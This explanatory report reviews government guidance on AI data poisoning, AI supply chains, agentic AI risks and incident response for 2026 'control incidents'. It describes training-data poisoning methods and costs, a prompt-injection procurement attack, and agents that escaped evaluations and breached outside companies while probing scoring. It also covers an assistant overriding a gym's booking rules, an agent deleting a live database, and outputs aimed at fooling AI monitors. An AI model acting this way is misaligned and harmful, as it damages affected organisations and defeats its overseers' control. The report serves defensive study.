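Much of the agencies' concern about web data comes from research published in 2023 on how someone with little money could insert material into the very large datasets that developers use for training. The NSA and its partners describe two of these methods.

In split-view poisoning, the domain-buying attack described earlier, the curator of a list of web addresses sees one version of a page and a developer later downloads another. The agencies say that buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a collection of image addresses and captions.

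Frontrunning poisoning exploits the predictable timing of data copies. Wikipedia, for example, publishes copies of its content twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, so the false text stays in the copy even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Researchers estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

Hashes work well against split-view poisoning, because the curator can calculate them before the attacker buys the domain. But data that has changed harmlessly, such as a resized image, also fails the check, and the agencies advise discarding everything that fails. For Wikipedia, the agencies suggest copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits until reviewers have checked them. Both measures depend on people noticing bad edits, and the agencies acknowledge that subtle ones could look valid to a human reviewer.

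Data gathered directly from the open web has no trusted original to hash, so the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources. For example, developers could accept a caption for an image only if the same pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then need to control many sites instead of one, but developers would lose true information that appears in only one place.

These figures measure how much data an attacker could control, not how much is needed to change a model. A joint study published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute concluded that a small number of documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, so an attacker may need far less than 6.5% of Wikipedia.

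This matters for one of the agencies' suggestions, which is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. If a collection contains a hundred poisoned documents, expanding it from one million documents to 100 million with clean data cuts the poisoned proportion from 0.01% to 0.0001%. That would weaken an attack that depends on the proportion, but not one that depends on the number of poisoned documents. The agencies limit the advice to cases with few poisoned examples, and note that it can't help a model that has already been trained.

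The 2023 work shows that cost is not much of an obstacle to poisoning training data, but neither line of research shows how often real attackers do this to commercial models. The agencies therefore call both techniques "viable threats", and the evidence supports that claim about feasibility.

The agencies are less clear about what a developer should do. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. They also concede that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering such data at scale, and call filtering a "best-effort endeavor". Taken literally, the advice would stop most small companies from training on web data but allow large ones to continue, even though nobody can yet tell them exactly how to filter it.

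### Australia's supply-chain guidance

The Australian guidance covers more than data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published it on 16 October 2025, for organisations that develop or buy AI systems. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US signed a joint version released in March 2026. More countries backed it than the agentic guidance that the Five Eyes agencies released two months later.

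NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists five parts of the supply chain: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. Its list is similar to Smith and Ingram's division of the attack surface, but it makes third-party services a separate item. That suits the furniture shop, which may never handle a model file because it rents access to a model over the internet.

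The joint version also added advice to quarantine and test AI data before fully adopting it, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026). During quarantine, the shop in the hash example could try to catch the contractor by having a second person label a random sample of the photographs before training. The test is worthwhile, but passing it wouldn't prove that the data is clean, because only 50 of the 20,000 labels (0.25%) are false. A sample of 200 would include none of them about 60% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 8% of the time.

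The agencies let organisations choose measures based on their own risks. They also want organisations to have a plan for responding to incidents in the AI supply chain, and say that ordinary supply-chain risk management still applies, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.

### An ingredients list for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software and the components inside those components. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used library, an organisation can search its SBOMs to find which products contain that library. With similar lists for AI models, a hospital could search for every model trained on a public dataset that turned out to be poisoned.

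CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July with partners from a dozen other countries, applies to all software, including AI. Its 17 data fields identify each component, its producer and its version, and describe the SBOM itself. CISA and its partners added no fields for AI, though they recognised that AI systems may need some. They also allow suppliers to leave files that aren't code out of an SBOM. An acceptable SBOM could therefore list every library in the shop's assistant but omit the training data.

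The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) tried to fill this gap on 12 May with a list of elements for an AI version of the software bill of materials (SBOM). The cyber agencies of all seven countries published the list together. It has 50 elements in seven groups: the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators.

It includes all 17 of CISA's fields but relabels seven of them for models. For example, "component producer" becomes "model producer". Another seven elements apply the same ideas to whole systems and datasets, such as a dataset's name, hash and licence. Most of the new elements describe how the system came to behave as it does and what data went into it, including the training method, the model's known limitations, and the sources, labelling and sensitivity of the data.

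Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology in the US, assessed how hard such information is to supply. Their assessments suggest that the fields closest to ordinary software are the easiest:

| Information | In CISA's general SBOM? | In the G7 list? | How hard to supply, according to Friedman and Leiserson |
|---|---|---|---|
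| Name and version | Yes | Yes | Mostly easy, but names vary and some datasets keep changing |
| Hash | Yes | Yes | Harder for very large or scattered collections |
| Licence | Yes | Yes | Can borrow from open-source practice |
| Model lineage (the models it was built from) | Partly, as a dependency | Yes | Difficult after heavy retraining or merging |
| Data sensitivity | No | Yes | No common scheme yet, but a list of tags seems feasible |
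| Original sources of the data | No | Yes | Often unknown to later users, or withheld |
| Cleaning and filtering of the data | No | Yes | Poorly defined |
| Security controls | No | Yes | Needs an agreed vocabulary first |

### Is the G7 list a minimum?

The G7's experts agreed on a list of minimum elements, which they described as a consensus that took about a year. The dispute since then has been about whether the list is really a minimum. Allan Friedman, who worked on SBOMs in several US government posts, told CyberScoop in *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI 'ingredients list'* that the G7 document was useful but that "these aren't the minimum elements."

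One of his reasons, that the G7 elements aren't mandatory, is weak because CISA's general list doesn't create new requirements either. The agencies themselves also describe the G7 list differently. Its text states that it creates no requirements, but the French agency ANSSI's announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), calls the elements "minimum requirements".

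Friedman and Leiserson make a better argument in their memo, that a minimum has to consist of items every supplier can fill in and every customer will read the same way. "Model version" comes close to meeting that test, but "security controls" doesn't, since one supplier might write a single line about encryption and another might attach forty pages.

The disagreement is hard to settle because people want the list for different purposes. A security team wants to trace a compromised component, a privacy officer wants to know whether the data includes personal records, and a defence ministry wants to know which countries the data came from. Each purpose adds fields, and each field costs suppliers money. Technical groups have also chosen fields of their own. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes 36 new fields for SPDX, one of the two main SBOM formats.

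The process behind the G7 list may also have contributed. Government experts negotiated the list, whereas software companies, open-source developers and security researchers helped write the original SBOM minimum in an open process. Friedman and Leiserson think the lack of broad participation left the G7 list without a shared view of what suppliers can deliver. They propose a shorter list as a starting point for discussion.

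Others were more positive. Dmitry Raidman of the security company Cybeats told CyberScoop that the G7 list covers 80% to 90% of what is needed, but not what happens while a system is running. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber welcomed the list but worried about how easily organisations could implement it. Both men have built tools that generate SBOMs for AI, so they stand to gain if the idea spreads.

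Raidman's criticism applies to any ingredients list, because a system that consults web pages and calls outside tools can change from one minute to the next. The G7 group discussed adding an element for a system's level of autonomy, which would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but left it out partly because countries may treat autonomy differently. It also warned that an SBOM for AI isn't enough by itself and has to connect to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

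### What the buyer of a closed model can do

The furniture shop probably rents a closed commercial model, meaning that the supplier keeps the weights and the training data. Many of the measures in the guidance are then out of its reach:

| Measure | Can the shop carry it out? |
|---|---|
| Check the training data, or its hashes | No, the supplier has the data |
| Verify and scan the model file | No, the file never leaves the supplier |
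| Ask for a certificate or an SBOM for AI | Yes, but it can't verify most of the answers |
| Protect its own documents, prompts and any data it supplies for further training | Yes |
| Monitor inputs and outputs, and test again after an update | Yes, but a backdoor may stay hidden |
| Compare the answers of several models | Yes, at extra cost |

The NSA's sheet recommends combining different models so that the others' outputs outweigh those of a poisoned one. This works less well if the suppliers trained their models on the same poisoned web pages, and the buyer has no way to find out whether they did.

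Certificates have a similar weakness. The agencies want model suppliers to certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data, so a supplier that had never looked for poisoning could honestly sign. The agencies also suggest that suppliers describe their filtering methods and provide test results, from which a buyer would learn more.

An SBOM for AI would be least complete on training data and model lineage, the information buyers most need. Many of the largest suppliers treat both as trade secrets, according to Friedman and Leiserson, who would still keep those fields in the standard and have suppliers mark them as known gaps. CISA's general rules already make a similar demand, requiring whoever writes an SBOM to state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld, so buyers can at least compare suppliers by what they refuse to disclose.

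For now, Friedman and Leiserson suggest that customers use contracts to require suppliers to know what is in their products and to answer specific questions about it. For example, after news that someone had poisoned a dataset, a customer could ask whether a model used it, instead of requiring a full list of the model's training data. Suppliers may accept this more readily because it requires less disclosure.

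Whether vendors comply will depend partly on who is asking. According to Hamer and colleagues, US officials at the 2025 supply-chain summit complained that even ordinary software vendors gave them partial SBOMs or claimed they couldn't produce one. One official found that their agency's size helped in such negotiations. A furniture shop doesn't have that advantage, so it can most dependably protect the data it controls. It can record who supplied each product manual, hash the approved version, restrict who can replace it, and check new manuals before the assistant reads them.

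## What changes when an AI system can act on its own?

The furniture shop's assistant has mostly answered questions so far, so a tampered product manual led to a wrong answer. Suppose the shop now lets an AI system order stock, agree terms with suppliers and pay them. The same kind of tampering could then make the system pay a stranger before anyone reads its output.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners, covers systems like this one. The agencies define an agentic AI system as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. Engineers connect the model to tools, outside data sources, memory and a planning process. A person normally sets the goal, the permissions and the conditions that start the agent, and the agent works out the steps. Some agents can create other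 agents to handle parts of a task.

The agencies give "minimise downtime for this server" as a sample goal. A conventional script for that job follows a list of actions chosen by a programmer. An agent gets only the goal, so nobody has a complete list of what it might do. Most of the problems the guidance describes follow from this.

### Five classes of risk

| Class | What goes wrong | An example from the agencies |
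|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | A calendar bot can see everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking |
| Design and configuration | Builders set up permissions, components or boundaries badly | A support agent checks permissions at start-up and still relies on the result after an attacker compromises a component |
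| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent with the goal of maximising uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots |
| Structure | Faults spread through connected agents and tools | One agent invents an answer and the next treats it as fact |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which decision caused an outcome | Several agents approve a wrong payment together, and each has only part of the log |

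The classes overlap. The agencies describe, under behaviour, an agent that installs patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The fault is that the agent has permission to delete logs and doesn't check whether the insider does, so this is at least as much a privilege problem as a behaviour problem.

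The uptime agent is a harder case because there is no attacker and tighter access wouldn't help much. An agent that manages updates has to be able to postpone them, so its permissions may already be right. The agencies also warn that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their abilities, but they cite no experiments for this.

One structural risk is that agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions and, according to the agencies, more often pick those with persuasive wording. An attacker can therefore publish a malicious tool under a familiar name, as the PyTorch attacker did with a package, and also write a persuasive description so that agents are more likely to choose it. The agencies recommend a standard format for descriptions, without persuasive language.

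### The recommended measures

The agencies list more than 100 practices under four stages:

- Design. Developers should give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any agent that isn't on it. They should also build in points where a person can interrupt the work, and give different functions to different agents.
- Development. Developers should train and test agents in simulated environments, restrict them to approved tools, and prevent them from changing their own privileges. They should also separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so that the agent that reads outside material isn't the one that acts on it.
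- Deployment. Organisations should start with little access and add more in phases. An agent should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, and should have no write access to logs, a rule that would have defeated the insider in the patching example.
- Operation. Organisations should monitor agents' internal steps as well as their inputs and outputs, and require human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, not the agent.

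The agencies don't rank these practices or estimate their cost, so a small company has little help in deciding where to begin. Some of the practices use AI to check AI. For example, the agencies suggest having a second agent compare new tasks with policy, and having several agents approve moderately risky actions. These checks help against random errors, but less against an attacker if the same text fools every agent. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

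### A procurement agent under attack

ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrate privilege risks with an agent that approves purchases and deals with suppliers:

1. The organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at deployment.
2. Other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions.
3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses.
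4. The attacker uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, and no alert goes off.
5. The logs record everything under the agent's trusted identity, so the activity looks legitimate and detection takes longer.

The agencies don't explain exactly how the attacker uses the tool to gain the agent's privileges. The tool might have access to the agent's secret key, which the attacker could copy. Or the tool might return text containing instructions that the agent follows, as in indirect prompt injection. The recommended measures work differently in these two cases.

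Separate identities for agents wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the procurement agent apparently had its own identity already. A separate identity for the tool would help more. If the tool could connect to other systems only under that identity, with permission only to look up delivery dates, an attacker who controlled the tool couldn't use it to do anything else on those systems. But if the tool's output leads the agent to make a payment, the agent sends the request itself, so the tool's narrow permissions don't block it.

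Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggested a stricter version in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). When an agent works for one person, each request should carry the identities of both the agent and the person, so that the logs show both. The agent should be able to do only what both are allowed to do. Suppose the agent may read contracts, change contracts and approve payments, while a clerk may only read contracts and request payments. While it works for the clerk, the agent can only read contracts, so an injected instruction to pay someone fails.

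This protection disappears when the agent works for the whole business, as a procurement agent probably does. Thakker would let such an agent run under its own identity, so its permissions have to be narrow.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a copied key. A key that expires after 15 minutes is useless the next day, but a payment takes seconds, and an attacker who still controls the tool may be able to copy the next key too. Thakker recommends tying the credential to one machine, or having a separate program attach it to requests so that the agent never holds it. He adds that neither measure stops a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. Short-lived credentials stop none of the five steps in the prompt injection case.

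A check at each request could stop the fraudulent payments in both cases, but only with the right rule. A rule that simply allows the procurement agent to approve payments would let every fraudulent payment through. A better rule would require the amount to match the contract and the supplier's bank account to be already on file. Even this can fail, because the agent can also change contracts and an attacker could use it to edit the contract to match the payment, so the check has to use records that the agent can't alter.

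Human approval could stop both the contract changes and the payments if the reviewer notices something wrong. But each request looks normal and comes from a trusted agent, and there may be hundreds of them. If an organisation made 300 payments a day, for example, and each took two minutes to review properly, the reviews would take ten hours. The organisation could instead reserve human review for large payments and changes to contracts or bank details.

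The most effective measure would have been to give the agent less access at the start. If it could draft payments and contract changes but not approve them, the attacker would have obtained only drafts. But the organisation would have lost some of the automation it wanted, and the agencies' scenario begins with the organisation granting broad access "to reduce friction".

### NIST's work on agent identity

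To check an agent's request, an organisation must know which agent made it and on whose behalf. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a NIST project on this problem in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They want to reuse existing standards where possible. OAuth, for example, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password, and the Model Context Protocol already uses it. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and SCIM creates and removes accounts across many systems.

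The project covers agents inside an organisation that controls both the agents and the systems they use. For now, it excludes agents from untrusted outsiders. If a supplier's agent contacted the furniture shop's agent to negotiate a price, the shop would need other guidance.

Booth and colleagues also asked how to apply least privilege, the agencies' most effective measure, when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. An administrator who grants everything the agent might need recreates the procurement scenario, but if the administrator grants very little, the agent keeps stopping to ask for permission. Temporary permissions for each sub-task are a compromise, but if the agent's own model decides when to grant them, an attacker who controls the model can request more access.

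In a post on 27 August, NIST wrote that many of the challenges are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". According to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, on the Japanese technology site @IT, the examples included people sharing their own login details with agents and access keys that stay valid for long periods. NIST also warned that people who receive too many approval requests start accepting them by reflex, as some already do with login prompts on their phones. One alternative it described is a "flight plan", a range of actions approved in advance, with a mechanism that stops the agent if it leaves that range.

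NIST published ten principles on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they make every agent traceable to whoever launched it, keep its access minimal and temporary, and record its actions where it can't alter them. They also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, so that a hijacked model can't approve its own requests. NIST considers that stopping a confused deputy attack takes several of these measures together, which fits the procurement case.

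Attackers also target identity systems. In September, NIST and CISA finalised guidance on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that programs present to one another. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes a case from the guidance in which foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Short-lived tokens would offer little protection in such a case, because the attackers could forge new ones.

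Organisations probably can't yet put some of the May advice into practice. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that agents need detailed responses from access systems that are still maturing. According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. More than 600 responses to the February paper helped shape the principles, and the project will end with a practice guide based on working demonstrations. NIST has also proposed versions of its control overlays for single agents and for groups of agents.

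### Which measures are new?

Almost every measure that would have helped in the procurement case is old. Least privilege dates from the 1970s, and businesses required a second signature on large payments long before they had computers. Network segmentation and zero trust also predate language models. Four of the agencies' other recommendations have weaker precedents in ordinary security.

The first is graduated autonomy, in which an organisation gives an agent more independence as it proves reliable. Companies have long released software in phases, but usually to give more users the same program rather than to give the program new powers. It is hard to decide when an agent is reliable enough for more independence. Suppose the shop's agent handles 300 purchases without a serious error. If future purchases resemble those 300, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%,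 at the usual 95% confidence level. And if nobody attacked the agent during the trial, its record is weak evidence of how it would respond to an attack.

Monitoring for goal drift means comparing an agent's current objective with an approved version before it acts. For example, the approved goal of an agent responsible for uptime might be to keep a server running with all security updates installed. If its current plan mentions only keeping the server running, the monitor should stop it. This works only if the plan describes what the agent will do, so the agencies also recommend checking whether the agent's observed behaviour matches its stated intentions.

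Agents may also behave differently when they are being tested. Malware authors have long designed programs to stay inactive in test environments, but an agent may learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. The agencies suggest varying the test conditions, including the timing and whether other agents are present. They admit that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording, and that gaps in these evaluations make reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible". This also weakens graduated autonomy, which depends on continuous evaluation to decide when to extend an agent's access.

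The remaining recommendation is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method for finding hazards, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Many older methods focus on how each component could fail. STPA also covers accidents that can happen when every component works as designed. This makes it suitable for AI agents, which can cause harm by correctly following a bad instruction.

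Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as money going to the wrong person, and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information comes back. Next they take each command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. For the command "approve payment", the answers might be:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
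|---|---|
| Missing when needed | A supplier goes unpaid and stops deliveries |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The agent pays an invoice that the shop doesn't owe |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before anyone has confirmed delivery |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Monthly payments continue after a contract ends |

Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. For example, the agent might reason correctly but still pay a false invoice because a compromised tool reported a delivery that was never made. The diagram would show that the payment depended on one unverified source, even if nobody had thought of that particular attack.

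ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend STPA-Sec, a security extension of STPA, and a related method, CAST, which traces an incident back to its causes. They report no trials of these methods on AI agents. STPA needs an accurate diagram of the system, and an agent that chooses tools or creates other agents while it runs can make the diagram out of date. An organisation could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which tools the agent can use, though this would make the agent somewhat less flexible.

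### When AI controls physical equipment

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) came out five months before the agentic guidance. It is for operators of critical infrastructure such as dams, water treatment works and power plants, where a wrong command can injure someone. US and Australian agencies led the work, and the document has nine signatories from seven countries, including Germany and the Netherlands.

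Under the four principles, operators should understand AI's risks, consider whether they need AI, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The agencies advise operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before turning to AI.

Engineers often describe a plant in levels, from sensors and valves at level 0, through controllers and control rooms, to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The agencies say that predictive models, which might spot an unusual vibration, typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically belong at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because these models can invent plausible falsehoods.

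One of the most useful recommendations is that the plant should push data out to the AI system, which should have no permanent connection back into the plant. In the agencies' fictional example, a model reads data about an industrial generator and tries to predict failures 30 days ahead, so that staff can schedule repairs. With this setup, an attacker who hijacks the model could cause staff to replace a good part or miss a failing one, but couldn't use the model's connection to switch the generator off.

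False alarms are a risk even without an attacker, and the agencies want operators to compare them with the base rate of real faults. Suppose a company has 1,000 generators, of which ten will fail next month. A model that catches 90% of coming failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy machines would raise nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so roughly 85% of its alarms would be false. Staff might start ignoring the alarms or shut down healthy machines unnecessarily.

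The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. They acknowledge that problems can still escalate before that person notices. The plant therefore also needs a fast automatic backup, such as a threshold at which it returns to conventional automation. Staff can also take manual control, but only if they still know how. The agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode those skills, and suggest training people to check its output against other sensors or their own senses.

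These principles are stricter about language models and safety than the agentic guidance, but more practical about sensitive settings. They show an operator which kinds of AI suit which parts of a plant, and how to connect them.

### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The strictest advice in the May guidance is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". But the document opens by observing that agents increasingly support mission-critical capabilities and operate in critical infrastructure and defence. CISA made the same observation when it announced the guidance.

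The agencies can describe a practice without approving of it, so there is no logical contradiction. An agent can also do low-risk work in a critical organisation, such as sorting maintenance requests at a power company. But the agencies don't define "low-risk", and they don't tell organisations to withdraw agents that already do riskier work.

Other parts of the guidance suggest a softer rule. The agencies' conclusion recommends "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies that riskier ones may follow. The agencies also specify that both several AI agents and a person should approve high-stakes actions, a measure an organisation would rarely need if it kept to low-risk tasks. The most consistent reading is that low-risk work is the default until standards and evaluations improve, and that anyone who goes further should use the stronger measures. The agencies should have said this plainly,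 because someone who reads only the introduction will think that anything beyond low-risk work is banned.

NIST's plans are hard to reconcile with a ban. Booth and colleagues proposed demonstrating agents that analyse security information and either recommend or take action, and they noted that the sensitivity of this information raises the risk. They also proposed demonstrating agents that develop and deploy software. The project would help organisations use agents in these ways with more control, although the May guidance, read literally, tells them not to use agents this way at all.

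Law firms focused on what the guidance could mean for clients. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advised organisations to expect growing compliance demands and to keep records they could use to defend how they reduce risk. On that view, a company that used agents for sensitive work would at least want a written explanation of how it reduces the risks.

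US officials have disagreed more openly about human oversight. At an event in Washington on 21 October, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a person must always be in the loop, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to restrict agents' privileges, monitor them continuously and have them report back. He also said he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges.

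The May guidance falls between these positions, requiring advance approval only for high-impact actions. That is easier to sustain than Phogat's rule and lets reviewers concentrate on those actions. Rojas's approach is reasonable for work that staff can undo, such as labelling support tickets, but weaker for making payments or deleting records, where a report afterwards may come too late.

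## What do agencies advise when the AI system itself breaks its limits?

Most security advice assumes that incidents are caused by an attacker, a human mistake or a technical fault. In summer 2026, several AI companies reported incidents that don't fit neatly into these categories, in which AI agents left their test environments and broke into the systems of real organisations.

Guidance on AI systems that break their own limits differs most from ordinary software security. A furniture shop uses logins, a firewall and patches to keep strangers out, and it has no reason to expect its stock-counting program to try to access the payroll. An AI agent can do that even when no attacker is involved and every component is working as designed.

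The closest precedent is the insider threat, an employee who misuses legitimate access. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* notes that NIST and CISA already have frameworks for managing insider threats. Like an employee, an agent has real credentials and works inside the organisation's defences. But a company can usually deal with one employee at a time, while hundreds of copies of an agent can act together. The company can also question an employee and look for a motive such as money or resentment, whereas an agent's account of its reasons may be wrong.

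### The incidents of summer 2026

The best-documented case involved OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. AI agents attacked the site from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, which had been taking part in a cyber security evaluation.

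METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* cites MIT Technology Review for a different account, in which the agents were looking for solutions to problems they had failed to solve. In that account, OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it.

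On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) adds Google and Meta to the list. The reports it links to include an 8 August NPR story about a Meta model that breached an outside firm during security testing and a Wall Street Journal story about Google's Gemini hacking three companies.

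Nobody has a reliable total for these incidents. Lebanon24 mentions one laboratory that disclosed six in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500, but that count covers only the incidents it found. At that rate, a company running 1,000 evaluations a day would have more than one incident a month. Johnson reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

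A much smaller case in Australia involved an ordinary user's AI assistant. ABC News reported on 10 August that the assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user hadn't approved and the assistant couldn't undo. ASD's ACSC responded with a reminder, described in GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The agency linked the case to the behaviour risks in its May guidance and advised people to approve and monitor their agents' actions, especially when other people's services are involved. It also advised online services to prepare for agents that find and exploit weaknesses quickly, for example by scanning their own software and authenticating users properly.

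### What counts as a control incident?

The main US guidance on AI systems that break their limits is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026. A *control incident* occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the agents' task or keep people in charge of them. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

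A *near-miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. If the shop's agent tried to open the payment system and a permission check stopped it, that would probably be a near-miss.

An event is a cybersecurity incident if its target is a system or its information, and a control incident if its source is the AI system. It can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. But an agent that moves machinery or makes a payment without authorisation may cause only a control incident.

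The October definition sets a much lower threshold than some earlier work on loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), deals with failures of human oversight that could have catastrophic consequences. The October definition covers a single unauthorised payment if it is significant. The agencies left a system of severity scores for future work, so for now each organisation has to decide what is significant.

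The definition also covers unwritten limits, because the operator's policies can be "implicit". IT Brew describes a case from May in which an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a live database and its backups. PocketOS's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. The agent may have broken no explicit rule, but any operator would implicitly expect an agent not to destroy the database it works on.

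Some of the summer's cases are harder to classify. If a developer tells an agent to break into a practice target, but a set-up error gives it a real company's address, the agent has left the intended scope, which suggests a control incident, but it has arguably followed its instructions. In the gym case, the gym set the booking rule, whereas the definition covers limits set by the agent's own operator. The case therefore counts only if the user implicitly expected the assistant to respect other people's rules.

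### The ten practices

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also suit those that deploy such agents. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying the practices particularly concern unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". Most of the earlier guidance focuses on systems in use, but a model may be at its riskiest before release, when developers are still testing what it can do.

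| Stage | Practice | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Minimal access, single-use infrastructure, a short list of permitted network destinations, a fast way to stop agents |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Drills, outside auditors, a channel for outsiders to report incidents, senior approval of risks before work starts |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watching the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network |
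| Detect | 4. Securing the monitors | Keeping agents away from monitoring tools and logs, and testing the monitors with simulated attacks |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserving model weights, test environments, time-stamped logs and rejected actions |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stopping the agents involved, pausing similar ones, revoking credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Rebuilding from trusted copies and checking every safeguard before a restart |
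| Report | 8. Affected parties | Telling everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through |
| Report | 9. Government | Making legally required reports, then sharing details voluntarily with NIST and the NSA |
| Report | 10. The public | Sharing information publicly where appropriate, as early as feasible |

Much of what NIST, the NSA and CISA advise for the preparation stage is familiar, but it rests on the unusual assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A developer's own agent is therefore likely to find an open port that would be a minor oversight around an accounting program. The agencies also want developers to restrict any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored, since shutting down the original wouldn't stop a copy elsewhere.

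Detection is difficult partly because AI agents issue so many commands. Lebanon24 cites research by the security company BeyondTrust in which coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, or roughly 46,000 a day. At ten seconds per command, a person would need about 127 hours to check a single day's commands. This helps explain why companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, as Johnson reports METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October.

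Under practice 4, developers should assume that an agent's output may contain exploits aimed at the AI monitor. If the monitor is a language model, the output could include an instruction to report no problems, which is a form of prompt injection. Johnson reads the document as a warning against relying solely on AI for monitoring, but the passage he quotes is about testing safeguards with both people and AI systems. In investigations, people should verify the key facts, and any model that cross-checks them should come from a different model family, according to National Law Review.

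The agencies also recommend canaries, which are decoys placed where an agent has no reason to go. A fake customer file, for example, could raise an alarm whenever something opens it. The technique is old and doesn't require anyone to interpret the agent's reasoning.

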